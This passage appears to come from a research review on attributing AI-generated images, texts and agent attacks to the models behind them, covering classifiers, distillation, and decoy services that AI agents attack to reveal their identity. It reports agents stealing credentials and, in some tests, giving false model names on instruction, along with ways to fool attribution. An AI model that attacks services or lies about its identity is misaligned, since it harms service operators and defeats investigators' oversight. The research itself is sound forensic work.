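In a test with 24 models from six families, *DNA* found the right family for 92% of images and the exact model for 89%. It rejected 93.7% of images from unknown sources, compared with 52% for the classifier of Livne and colleagues, but its unknown sources were easier to reject. Half of these images were real photographs, and the rest came from three generators whose autoencoders differed from all the listed ones, which is the difference the family step detects. The unknown sources in the other study included many close relatives of listed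 generators. An unlisted SDXL fine-tune that kept SDXL's autoencoder would probably pass the family step, and *DNA* would then name the wrong SDXL model.

The method also needs the weights of every model in its reference set, so the set can't include closed generators such as Midjourney and DALL·E 3. At best, it could reject their images as coming from none of the models in the set, but the study didn't test whether it would.

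### Learning from unlabelled images

Another approach is to show the classifier images from the internet whose generators are unknown. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, tried this on a narrower question, whether an image came from DALL·E 3. They began with a simple classifier trained on 200 DALL·E 3 images and 67 images from each of three other generators.

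The researchers then added a mixture of unlabelled images to imitate what an investigator might collect online. The mixture had 67 images from each of 14 sources, including real photographs, Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly, SDXL and DALL·E 3. During training, they treated every unlabelled image as "not DALL·E 3", although this was wrong for the 67 that DALL·E 3 made. On its own, this would lead the classifier to label every image "not DALL·E 3". They prevented that by limiting the classifier's average loss (a measure of error) on the labelled images to about twice its original level.

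The method modestly improved results on the three hardest generators. AUROC rose from 0.925 to 0.936 for Midjourney, from 0.926 to 0.942 for Firefly and from 0.862 to 0.903 for SDXL, raising the average from 0.904 to 0.927. If the scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of DALL·E 3 images would falsely accept about 34% of images from these generators, down from 42%.

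All three generators were in the unlabelled mixture, so this result doesn't show how the method handles a completely new one. The test is closer to the case of a generator whose images are already circulating online but which nobody has enrolled. Thieu and colleagues found that the method still helped when about half of the unlabelled images came from DALL·E 3, which is encouraging because an investigator couldn't control the mixture. However, the images came from several datasets, so the classifier may have learned differences in subject or file format as well as differences between generators.

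This approach would not have helped with the Hugging Face intrusion, which came mainly from a model whose outputs were not widely circulated. It is more promising for popular image generators, whose pictures spread quickly.

### Compressed and reposted images

Most images that reach an investigator have been through at least one website or messaging app, which may shrink and compress them. *DNA* was far less accurate on such images. On images from the Stable Diffusion 2 family, its accuracy at naming the exact model fell from 96% on the original files to 9% after ordinary JPEG compression. In small trials with 100 images per platform, accuracy was 55% for images uploaded to and downloaded from Facebook, 20% for Telegram and 6% for WeChat.

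Nearly all of this loss came from the family step. When the researchers supplied the right family, the second step still identified the right model for 82% of the JPEG images and 81% to 99% of those from the three platforms. The family step appears to have rejected most of the compressed images instead of assigning them to the wrong family. Rejection is the safer mistake, but as with the Italian-trained text classifier, the result was "none of these" even though the source was on the list.

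The researchers recovered much of the lost accuracy by restoring compressed images with another neural network and adding a special test for Stable Diffusion 2. Accuracy rose to 75% after JPEG compression, 84% after sharing on Facebook, 92% on Telegram and 55% on WeChat. False matches rose from 4 to 10 out of 500 images from the other listed families. The special test works for only one family, so these figures may not carry over to the other five.

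Livne and colleagues trained their classifier on compressed, blurred and resized copies of images as well as the originals, so that it could better handle altered images. It scored 98.0% on unaltered images from 25 generators, compared with 98.9% for a version trained only on originals. Its accuracy declined gradually as the alterations got stronger, and heavy blur reduced it the most.

The training worked by changing which details the classifier used. The version trained on originals relied on the finest texture, which compression and blur tend to remove. When the researchers filtered out the finer half of the detail, that version's accuracy fell to 14%, while the version trained on altered copies was still 83% accurate.

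These robustness tests were all closed-set, so the study doesn't report how well the classifier rejects unlisted generators after an image has been altered. Each test also applied only one alteration, whereas a reposted screenshot may have been cropped, resized and compressed more than once. An investigator should therefore try to get the original file, and treat the 52% average rejection rate as applying only to images as the dataset supplied them.

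Adding fine texture to an image can also mislead a classifier. To learn what their classifier relied on, Livne and colleagues took the fine texture from one generator's images and added it to real photographs, a grey rectangle and images from other generators. The more they added, the more often the classifier attributed the result to the generator that had supplied the texture. They didn't test deliberate attempts to fool the classifier, but the experiment suggests that someone with a few images from a listed generator could make a picture from another source look like that generator's work.

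## Which system is blamed when the true one is not on the list?

An innocent system can be blamed even if nobody copies its style. When a method fails to reject an outside source, it picks the listed system that fits best. If that is the same system every time, it receives all the false accusations.

Suppose an investigator uses a list of eleven systems to examine 100 incidents. Thirty come from Birch, which is on the list, and the method attributes 27 of them to Birch and rejects the other three. Another 20 come from an unlisted relative of Birch, and the method attributes 16 of these to Birch and rejects four. The remaining 50 come from the other ten listed systems, and the method attributes them all correctly. Of the 43 attributions to Birch, 16 (37%) are false, while none of the attributions to the other ten systems are. The average share of false attributions across the eleven systems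 is only about 3%, so anyone who saw just the average would trust an attribution to Birch far too much.

The unlisted source may resemble a listed system because it is a newer version, a fine-tune, or a model trained on that system's outputs. An unrelated source may also resemble a listed system because both ran in the same harness or did the same task.

### Newer versions

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a new model version disrupts attribution, using texts of 90 to 220 words. They trained attribution methods on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested them on three later versions from each family.

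Their own method, ATLAS, starts with a small open-weight language model and learns a separate set of adjustments for each family that make the model better at predicting that family's text. To attribute a new text, ATLAS compares the probabilities that the adjusted versions give to each word (strictly, each token). It divides a family's probability by each rival's, caps each ratio at 1, and multiplies the ratios together. For example, if the probabilities are 40% for Birch, 20% for Cedar and 10% for Elm, Birch scores 1, Cedar scores 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and Elm scores 0.1/0.4 × 0.1/0.2, or 0.125. ATLAS averages these scores over the text and names the family with the highest average. No word can add more than 1 to a family's total, so a few very unusual words can't decide the result.

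Ko and colleagues also changed the subject matter, from news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews to patents and forum questions, and reworded the instructions. They compared ATLAS with nine other methods:

| What changed after training | ATLAS accuracy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| Subject matter and instructions | 97.97% | 95.31% |
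| Model version | 84.30% | 71.98% |
| All of these | 74.27% | 65.27% |

A new version therefore reduced accuracy much more than a new subject did. ATLAS did best, leading by 9 points in the hardest test, but it still got about a quarter of those texts wrong.

These figures measure how often ATLAS named the right family. ATLAS learned Claude's style from Claude Opus 4.6 alone, and the test counted it as correct if it attributed a text by Opus 5 to Claude. An investigator who reported the listed model, Opus 4.6, would have blamed the wrong model.

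The family errors were also concentrated on Claude. In the hardest test, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, while it correctly attributed more than 92% of Claude's own. Each family contributed the same number of texts, so at least 43% of the texts it attributed to Claude came from other families. An investigator who knew only that ATLAS was wrong 26% of the time would have underestimated the risk of wrongly blaming Claude.

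This result also shows that the system blamed isn't always the true one's closest relative. Most texts from the newer Gemini models looked more like the old Claude's texts than the old Gemini's, judging by the patterns ATLAS had learned.

Adding the new version to the list is only a partial solution, because two versions can be hard to tell apart even when both are listed. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers to choose between pairs of Llama models from single responses. Using all the text measurements together, the classifiers were right 61% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) had a similar problem with Llama 2 and Llama 3, and its error rates depended on which of the two it was testing for.

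### Fine-tunes

A light fine-tune barely changes how a model writes or draws, so its outputs still look like the base model's. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with image generators in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*. Their method, LineagePrint, averages measurements from several images by the same source and finds the listed base model with the nearest average. It matched light fine-tunes and merges (models made by blending the weights of others) to their base model in 551 of 576 sets of images.

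The step that matches a fine-tune to its base model found the right one in only 1 of 360 sets when the fine-tune had heavily changed the style of the images. This step picks the nearest base model and cannot reject them all, so it presumably matched the other 359 sets to the wrong one. If a fine-tune is heavy, false blame may therefore fall on an unrelated model instead of the base model.

Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model by training small add-ons on maths problems, then applied each add-on at strengths from 5% to 100%. The higher the strength, the easier it was to distinguish the adapted model from its base. But Llama models adapted at neighbouring strengths were nearly indistinguishable from each other. An investigator might therefore be able to tell that someone had modified Llama, but not which of several similar modifications was responsible.

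The SDXL fine-tunes that so often escaped rejection in the previous section fit the same pattern.

### Models that imitate other models

A distilled model (the student) may write like the model whose outputs it was trained on (the teacher), even if its base model comes from a different developer. To test this, Ko and colleagues trained a version of ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini only, and gave it texts from six students with known teachers. It identified the right teacher family for all six.

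Two of the students were built on the same base model, Qwen3-8B. ATLAS attributed 94% of the texts to GPT when the teacher was a GPT model, and 63% to Gemini when the teacher was a Gemini model. The teacher therefore affected attribution much more than any trace of the shared base did. These results depend on the majority of nearly 2,000 texts per student. A single message would be much weaker evidence, since ATLAS attributed 31% of the Gemini student's texts to GPT.

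The teacher's style can also survive further training by other people. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCOUT, which compares how often models use certain sequences of parts of speech, such as the verb, pronoun and verb in "Let me try". Jang, Kim and colleagues applied it to twelve public models descended from Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. Various groups had done the further training, using no more R1 text for ten of the twelve. SCOUT still identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve.

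Such methods can help find out where a model came from, for instance if a developer suspects a competitor of training on its outputs. They are dangerous if someone mistakes the teacher for the model behind the incident. If one of ATLAS's six student models had written a threatening message, ATLAS would probably have named a model family that had nothing to do with the message.

This could happen with widely used models too. Ko and colleagues gave the three-family version of ATLAS texts from models with no reported teacher. It attributed 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts and 92% of Grok-4.7's to GPT, and 85% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. These results don't prove that the models were distilled from GPT or Claude, since models might also pick up similar habits from similar training methods or AI-written web pages. But the risk of false blame is the same whatever the cause. The wrongly blamed family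 can also change between releases. MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo's texts mostly resembled Claude's, but ATLAS attributed more than half of MiniMax-M3's to GPT.

ATLAS can reject a text if none of its adjusted versions of the original model predicts the text better than the original does. This rule rejected 68% of texts from Falcon3-7B and 75% from Granite-3.0-8B, two models with no reported distillation from the three families. It hardly helped with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.7, rejecting only 0.1% and 0.2% of their texts.

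Evidence from inside a model may point to a different relative than other evidence does. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares patterns in how models direct their attention to earlier parts of a text. It found distilled models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, almost identical to their bases, with similarity scores of at least 0.987. For that model, this evidence points to Qwen. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the probabilities that models assign to candidate teachers' outputs to trace DeepSeek's official R1 distillations to R1. Qwen and R1 are both correct answers about the origins of the Qwen-14B distillation, because its weights came from Qwen and its later training data from R1, but neither is the model itself.

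The teacher may also be missing from the list. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher and set the threshold without that teacher's students, their method wrongly named another teacher for 5 of 19 students. When they included those students in setting the threshold, there were no such errors. The first result is more relevant to an investigation, since nobody can tune a threshold to a teacher they don't know about. SCOUT made no false acceptances in similar tests, but it names a teacher only if the best match is clearly better than the second best. When Jang and colleagues added close relatives to its list, it identified the exact teacher much less often.

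Adding the student itself to the list of candidates is more promising. Modarres and colleagues tested three student-teacher pairs and found that classifiers could tell the student from its teacher 75%, 78% and nearly 100% of the time. Once a student is on the list, it can therefore be easier to tell from its teacher than one Llama model is from another.

### Shared harnesses and tasks

Two unrelated models can leave similar traces because they run in the same harness. Suppose an investigator has recorded Birch only in OpenHands and Cedar only in OpenCode. A classifier trained on those recordings may learn to recognise the harnesses instead of the models, and would then identify an unlisted model running in OpenHands as Birch. The poor results when browsing agents changed harness make this plausible, although that study didn't test a change of harness together with an unlisted model.

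Chen and colleagues showed that a shared component can change which image generator is blamed. They took Stable Diffusion 1.5 and replaced only its decoder, the part that turns the compressed code into pixels, with the one from Stable Diffusion 2.1. LineagePrint then attributed all 24 sets of images to Stable Diffusion 2.1. But images from SDXL, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 kept their original attribution after passing through another family's autoencoder.

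Models can be harder to tell apart when a task leaves them little freedom. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on general prompts and tested it on particular kinds of writing by the same eight models. It identified the right model for 85% of explanations, 88% of creative pieces and 95% of arguments or advice. Accuracy fell to 36% when the models rewrote a text and 39% when they combined information from several sources. A strong resemblance between two rewritten press releases may therefore be due more to the original text than to the model.

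An investigator can remove the effect of the task by giving every candidate the same prompt and subtracting their average response. In a test with eight model families, doing this with numerical summaries of the texts' meaning raised accuracy from 66% to 84%. But the investigator needs the original prompt, which perhaps only the operator has. The average in this test also included the true source's response, which would be missing if that source were not on the list.

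### When several models were involved

When several models act together, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, no single name is right for the whole log. Treating the log as the work of one system can even implicate a model that took no part. Suppose Birch and Elm each carry out half of an attack, and Birch pauses for 2 seconds between actions while Elm pauses for 10. The average pause is 6 seconds, so if Cedar typically pauses for 6 seconds, a method that uses the average will match the log to Cedar. LineagePrint could make the same kind of mistake with images, because it averages a whole set on the assumption that one generator made it.

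The investigator should first divide the log by session, account or process, and attribute each part separately. Some parts may be too short for a reliable match, and a part may still contain output from more than one model, because some harnesses switch between models within one session.

A text is harder to divide between models when one drafts it and another rewrites it. When Modarres and colleagues had a language model paraphrase whole responses, their classifier still identified the model that wrote the original 72% of the time, down from 81%. So the model that wrote the draft may get all the blame even though another produced the final wording. ATLAS did much worse when people wrote part of the text. It named the right model for only 42% of the mixed human and AI articles in OpenTuringBench, though this was still the best result of the ten methods. Ko and colleagues leave identifying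 who wrote which part to future work.

### Naming only the family

Some of these errors disappear if the investigator names only a model family. If the unlisted relative in the opening example is a newer version of Birch, all 43 attributions to "the Birch family" are correct, and the false share falls from 37% to zero. If the relative is another developer's model that imitates Birch, the 16 errors remain.

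Naming the model's family works best when the missing model is very similar to a listed one, although that similarity also makes the exact name unreliable. Another OpenTuringBench test replaced small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with versions of about 70 billion parameters, and ATLAS still named the right source 99.7% of the time. Modarres and colleagues found the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 the hardest Llama pair to tell apart.

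But ATLAS was already naming only families when it attributed more than half of the newer Gemini texts to Claude. Family names also did little for the browsing agents, whose errors mostly crossed family lines. And even a correct family name may not lead to anyone who can identify the operator:

| True source, missing from the list | Is "the Birch family" correct? | Could Birch's developer find the operator in its logs? |
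|---|---|---|
| Newer Birch, hosted by its developer | Yes | Yes, if it kept them |
| Another company's self-hosted fine-tune of Birch | Yes | No |
| Another developer's model, distilled from Birch | No, only the style comes from Birch | No |
| Unrelated model in a harness recorded only with Birch | No | No |

Identifying the family of a self-hosted fine-tune is still useful because it can rule out other families, but a family like Qwen includes hundreds of thousands of possible models.

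"Family" also needs a definition. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) takes its family labels from provider and model names, and warns that these don't prove shared weights or training. A shared architecture isn't enough either. Playground v2 uses SDXL's architecture, but its developers trained it from scratch, and Chen and colleagues found its fingerprint as far from SDXL's as from those of older Stable Diffusion families. *DNA* recognises families by their autoencoders, so it could assign a new developer's model to a family just because it reuses that family's autoencoder. An investigator who reports a family should specify whether the evidence points to shared weights, a shared component or just a similar style.

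## Can an agent's own statement of its identity be trusted?

An agent that states which model it runs on can give an investigator the model's exact name, even when that model is missing from the reference set and comparison with known systems could not identify it. But the name may be false, either because the operator told the agent to lie or because the model misidentifies itself.

### Decoys that require a name

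Pasquini and colleagues tested such statements by building three decoy services for AI agents to attack. The first posed as a server using MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The second posed as a change-approval desk that agents contacted through A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. The third was a machine that accepted remote logins over SSH. Each offered a reward, such as access keys, but required callers to name their model. The first two also required several pieces of writing, such as a risk assessment or a plan for undoing a change, which the researchers could compare with known models' writing.

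The models were more likely to give their true names when the request looked like an ordinary part of the service. In a side test with five models, they entered their true names in a required field for the model's name in 14 of 15 runs. When the researchers instead planted an instruction in the server's text to report the name, the models identified the instruction as a trick and gave their true names in none of 30 runs.

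In the main test, 15 models attacked the decoys with seven kinds of goal, such as stealing credentials or getting in unnoticed. Each model ran in three harnesses, except Claude Opus 5, which ran only in Claude Code. Guessing would identify the right model about 7% of the time:

| Decoy | Name alone | Writing style alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
| A2A desk | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
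| SSH machine | 84% | No text collected | No text collected |

The ranges cover tests with familiar harnesses and tasks, tests with an unfamiliar harness, and tests with an unfamiliar task. Style was much more distinctive for some models than for others. With familiar harnesses and tasks, style was enough to identify Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs but GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

The combined method accepts the first valid name the agent gives and uses the style classifier only when there isn't one. The classifier never checks a name the agent has given, so it can't detect a false one, which is why it adds only two or three percentage points.

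The agents also named their harness correctly in 85% of A2A runs and 81% of SSH runs. A fourth decoy used the elimination tests described earlier instead of asking for names, and it identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs. An operator can't defeat these tests just by telling the model to lie.

### Why one statement can mislead

Only 49% of the names the agents gave were correct. Another 25% were placeholders, such as a single letter, 18% were the names of retired models, and 7% were company names without a model. Just 1% were the names of other models among the 15 in the test.

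These figures make the agents look less reliable than they were, because some runs included a huge number of attempts. In one, Grok-4.6 tried to open a session 123 times under 69 names, counting spelling variants, and gave its true name only once. Agents gave their true name at least once in 89% of runs, but they gave at least one false name in 32% and both true and false names in 25%.

Pasquini and colleagues deal with this by taking the first valid name. A name is valid if it has the right format, refers to a language model and isn't on a blacklist of placeholders and commonly borrowed names. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then its own, then another old Claude model. The rule skips the first six and picks the seventh. It also works on the Grok run, which began and ended with GPT-4o. Across all runs, the rule was right 89%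 of the time, compared with 76% for taking the first name, valid or not.

An ordinary server probably won't refuse a false name and ask again, so its log may contain only one name. In that case the 76% figure is the better guide, though it may be too high for ordinary servers because it comes from services designed to encourage truthful answers.

The rule works because the false names are predictable. On the MCP server, 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 claimed to be GPT-4o. A blacklist can filter out these names because hardly any current attacker would be using those models. But it can't filter out a false name that belongs to a current model. For example, on the SSH machine, GLM-5.3-Flash sometimes called itself GLM-5.3, which is a different model in the same test.

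A blacklist also needs regular updating, because future models will misidentify themselves as today's models, which will be outdated by then. And it would reject a correct name if an attacker was using a blacklisted model. This is most likely with open-weight models, which people can keep running long after a newer version comes out.

### Models that misname themselves

Models often fail to identify themselves exactly, even when nobody has told them to hide their identity. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models to identify themselves ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 answers (8%) gave the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as GPT-4o-mini all ten times.

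Most models do better if they only have to name their family. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the right family in 314 trials, with only six confused answers or refusals, but never gave their exact model name. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, found that the latest Claude and OpenAI models also identified their family, but not their version or their size within the range, when they had no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

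A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, asked 190 models short questions in eight languages, also without a system prompt. About 60% of the models gave another family's name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers contained this error, and the median model made it less than 1% of the time. A few models therefore account for most of the errors. The error rate can also depend on the language. Claude Opus 4.8 misnamed itself only in Chinese, whereas Qwen2.5 models did so often in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese.

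Asking an agent repeatedly what it is doesn't necessarily expose a false name. When three versions of Kimi K2 misnamed themselves, they claimed to be Claude 95% to 100% of the time. An investigator who got the same answer in ten separate sessions could easily take it as confirmed.

*Some models don't identify with their official name*, an earlier survey of 102 models, suggests two reasons why models misidentify themselves. Early models called themselves ChatGPT because it was almost the only AI assistant mentioned in their training text. Later models may also have learned a different name from training on another model's outputs.

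Because of the second cause, the same training data can give a model both a false name and a misleading writing style. For example, the ATLAS classifier attributed most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and most of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the earlier Kimi models claimed to belong to those same families, respectively. This is only suggestive, because the models that made the claims are different versions from the ones misattributed, but it means that a match between an agent's stated name and its writing style is weaker evidence of its identity than it looks.

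A model's claimed identity doesn't always match its writing style. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that Kimi K3 claimed to be Claude in four of ten runs on 17 July 2026, but used one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's characteristic phrases in 11% of responses, compared with 88% for Sonnet itself. By 20 July, the false claims had stopped, probably because the provider had changed something. An investigator who questioned Kimi K3 a few days after an incident could therefore have got a different answer from the one in the log.

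Newer models may misidentify themselves less often. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity through stories, puzzles and follow-up questions. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. These questions were designed to cause mistakes, so the rates don't measure how often models would give a false name if a server simply asked for one.

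### Where an agent's name comes from

DeepSeek-V4-Flash never named itself correctly in Yan and colleagues' tests, but the first-valid-name rule identified it in 91% of its runs against the decoys. This is probably because an agent has other sources of information about itself. Its harness may include the model's name in the instructions or store it in a settings file that the agent can read. If so, the agent is mostly repeating a name from its configuration, and that name is only as reliable as the configuration.

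The configuration can be wrong without the operator knowing. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined companies that resell access to well-known models. It found services sold under one model's name whose responses matched the fingerprint of a different model. An operator who used such a service would enter the advertised name, and the agent would repeat it. The operator's records would match the agent's statement because both came from the same false advertisement.

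Developers may also release models for public testing under codenames and instruct them to use only those names, as *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes. One of these models, Ox Alpha, turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash. During the test, an agent running on it could have followed its instructions and given its name as "Ox Alpha". An investigator might then have concluded that the source was missing from the reference set, even if GLM-5.3-Flash was in it.

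Some operators also have a commercial reason to hide what their agents are. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), researchers visited websites with an ordinary browser, changing only how it identified itself. When it claimed to be ChatGPT's browsing agent, 19.3% of the sites that accepted the ordinary browser refused it. Sites also refused a simpler program that declared an AI name, but 61% to 69% of those refusals disappeared when it claimed to be Chrome. These labels identify a product rather than the model inside it, but the results show that a false identity doesn't imply a malicious purpose. The price-comparison firm in the opening example might have disguised its agent just to collect prices.

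### Agents told to give a false name

Pasquini and colleagues also tested deliberate lies. For six of their models, they added an instruction to the system prompt never to reveal the model's identity and to give a particular false name when asked. The name was Gemini 3.6 Flash, Seed 2.1 Turbo or Muse Spark 1.3. All three are real models, so the names passed the validity rule, but none was among the 15 models in the test.

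The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs and their own in the other 8%. The A2A desk then produced these results:

| Method | Right model, no instruction to lie | Right model, told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Name alone | 95% | 8% |
| Writing style alone | 81% | 77% |
| Combined | 100% | 8% |
| Combined, accepting only names of enrolled models | 100% | 79% |

The combined method failed as badly as names alone because it did not use style once it had a valid name. Lying hardly affected the style classifier, since the instruction to lie changed what the agents called themselves but apparently not much about how they wrote a plan for undoing a change.

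The last row shows the fix that Pasquini and colleagues propose, which is to ignore any name that doesn't belong to an enrolled model and use style instead. The 79% is the sum of the 8% of runs in which the agent gave its true name anyway and 77% of the remaining 92%.

That 77% may be optimistic. In the main test, style identified the right model in only 54% of A2A runs, even with familiar harnesses and tasks. The six models don't seem unusually easy to recognise, since their style scores in the main test averaged about 53%. But every agent in the lying test had the same goal, and the classifier had already seen each model, harness and task. An investigator facing a less familiar attack would probably get a lower score.

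One line in a system prompt is often enough to make a model use another model's name. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested 38 pairings of a model with a false identity, each assigned by such a line. In 29 of them, the model gave the false name in at least 90% of its answers. An agent's confident statement of its identity is therefore poor evidence for rejecting an operator's denial or for attributing the incident to the model named.

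A better approach may be to ask questions that seem unrelated to identity. *CAPTA* lets an online service identify a visiting agent's model through multiple-choice questions, presented as a check before access. When asked to pick a colour of the rainbow, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20. With ten such questions, the method identified the correct model from a list of 25 99% of the time. It was right 98.5% of the time for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model that always called itself GPT-4o-mini.

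An assumed identity may weaken this kind of evidence without making it useless. *Forty Questions* (2026) identified models by comparing their one-word answers with profiles of 94 models. With 31 questions asked four times each, it identified all 14 models in one test. When the system prompt called them "Ava, a friendly assistant", accuracy fell to 91%. However, that persona didn't claim to be a rival model, and the researchers could ask more than a hundred questions, which investigators can't do once an attack is over.

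### False names that are on the list

All three false names in the lying test belonged to models outside the panel, so the test didn't cover an agent claiming to be a model inside it. The repaired method would accept that claim without checking style. If agents gave the false name as often as before, the method would attribute about 92% of runs to the falsely named model and only 8% to the true one. This gap is serious because a reference set mostly contains well-known models, whose names an operator is most likely to think of.

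Investigators could reduce the risk by accepting a name only if the writing also resembles that model's. Requiring the named model to be the closest match would reject about half of all true names on these decoys. Requiring it to be among the three closest would be more practical, since with familiar harnesses and tasks the true model was among them in 67% of MCP runs and 78% of A2A runs. If lying doesn't affect style, a false name picked at random from the other 14 models would pass about one time in six, because on average about 2.2 or 2.3 of those 14 are in the top three.

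An operator may not pick at random, though. A model that had learned from Claude's outputs and claimed to be Claude might pass this check easily. Style can also be a deliberate disguise. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed that an inference service can make one model pass as another in fingerprint checks.

### True names that are not on the list

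Accepting only enrolled names also means rejecting an agent's true statement when its model isn't enrolled. In a small live deployment, one decoy recorded an attack that Pasquini and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in their test. The model's name must have come from the agent's own statement, because the style classifier can return only enrolled models.

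The repaired method would have ignored that statement and wrongly named one of the 15 enrolled models. The same would happen with any truthful agent running on a model outside those 15, as long as the agent had written some text.

Suppose that agents give an unlisted name in 30 attacks, and that 20 of them are truthful agents on unlisted models and 10 are lying agents on enrolled ones. Accepting the names identifies the right model 20 times. Using style instead identifies at most 10, and about eight at the 77% rate. If the proportions were reversed, accepting the names would be right 10 times and using style about 15. The better rule depends on which kind of attacker is more common, and a handful of live cases isn't enough to determine that.

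The live case is less certain than the laboratory results because the researchers knew which model was running in the laboratory but had no record to check against in the live attack. The agent named a model and a harness from the same company, which makes its statement slightly more credible, though an operator could have made up both names. An investigator can still use the statement to choose which model to enrol next. If text collected from DeepSeek-V4.1 on the same decoy were no closer to the attacker's text than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was, the investigator would have little reason to prefer the name the agent gave.

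## Does declining to answer in doubtful cases prevent false blame?

When an agent's stated name and its writing style are both weak evidence, an investigator can decline to name a system. This prevents false blame if the method assigns low probabilities in the cases it would get wrong. It doesn't help when the method assigns a high probability to a known candidate but the true source is not among the candidates. Investigators therefore need to know what the probability means and which sources the testers checked it on.

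### What a 90% probability means

A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When it names a system with 90% confidence, it should be right 90% of the time.

Suppose testers run a method on traces from listed systems. It gives about 90% confidence in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. An investigator then uses it on real incidents, which include 100 similar traces with the same results and 50 traces from unlisted systems. The method also gives about 90% confidence for those 50 but is wrong about all of them, so its accuracy at that confidence level falls to 90 out of 150, or 60%. If it had given the unlisted traces 30% confidence instead, its 90% confidence answers would have stayed reliable. The test results would be the same in both cases because the test included no traces from unlisted systems, so calibration measured on listed systems can't show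 whether the method's confidence is reliable for unlisted ones.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested this with photographs of birds. Their classifier could choose from 100 listed species, with another 100 left out, and they rejected images whose highest probability fell below a threshold. This method wrongly accepted 16% of the images of unlisted species. Among the unlisted images that the classifier had given a probability of 90% or more, it wrongly accepted 44%, and people are least likely to double-check these mistakes.

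In a similar test on aircraft, replacing an older image network with a stronger one raised the share of listed images that the classifier accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised false acceptance among the high-confidence unlisted images from 48% to 87%. Chen, Xiao and Fang point out that recalibrating on listed classes wouldn't solve this, because it changes the confidence assigned to a match without checking whether the match is good enough.

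Their own method checks whether the image lies close to known examples of the proposed class, whether that class fits clearly better than its rivals, and whether the image fits the listed data as a whole. On a hard set of ImageNet photographs, it cut high-confidence false acceptance from 76% to 34% while rejecting slightly fewer listed images. That is a large improvement, but the method still accepted about a third of the most misleading images.

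### When declining is the better choice

Suppose for now that the probabilities are correct. Let a wrong name cost 1, a right name cost nothing, and declining cost d. If the best candidate has probability p, naming it has an expected cost of

p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Declining does harm d whatever the truth is, while naming a system has an expected harm of 1 − p. Naming is therefore the better choice when p is at least 1 − d. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. If blaming the wrong system is five times as bad as naming nobody, d is 0.2 and the investigator should name a system only when p is at least 80%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Declining usually does some harm, because the agent may still be running.

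According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), the rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. This is true, but small errors in the probabilities matter only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with d at 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, since both are above 80%. Leaving out sources outside the known candidates can cause much larger errors.

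### Fewer answers, fewer mistakes

Selective classification combines a classifier with a rule for choosing which cases it answers. The aim is to make as few mistakes as possible without declining more than a set share of cases. Suppose a calibrated method examines 100 traces, all from listed systems:

| Highest probability | Traces | Expected wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 |
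| 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |

If the method answers every case, it will give 10.6 wrong names out of 100 on average. If it declines the 50% cases, it will give 5.6 out of 90, or about 6%. Declining the 70% cases as well lowers the error rate to about 3%, and answering only the 99% cases lowers it to 1%. The benefit per declined case shrinks, from five wrong names avoided in the first ten cases to two in the last twenty.

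The expected errors in the table are calculated from the probabilities alone, without knowing which answers were wrong. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes a general version of this, which Chow proved in 1970. Under the optimal rule, the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. This helps an investigator who never learns the truth about most cases, but it fails when the probabilities are wrong.

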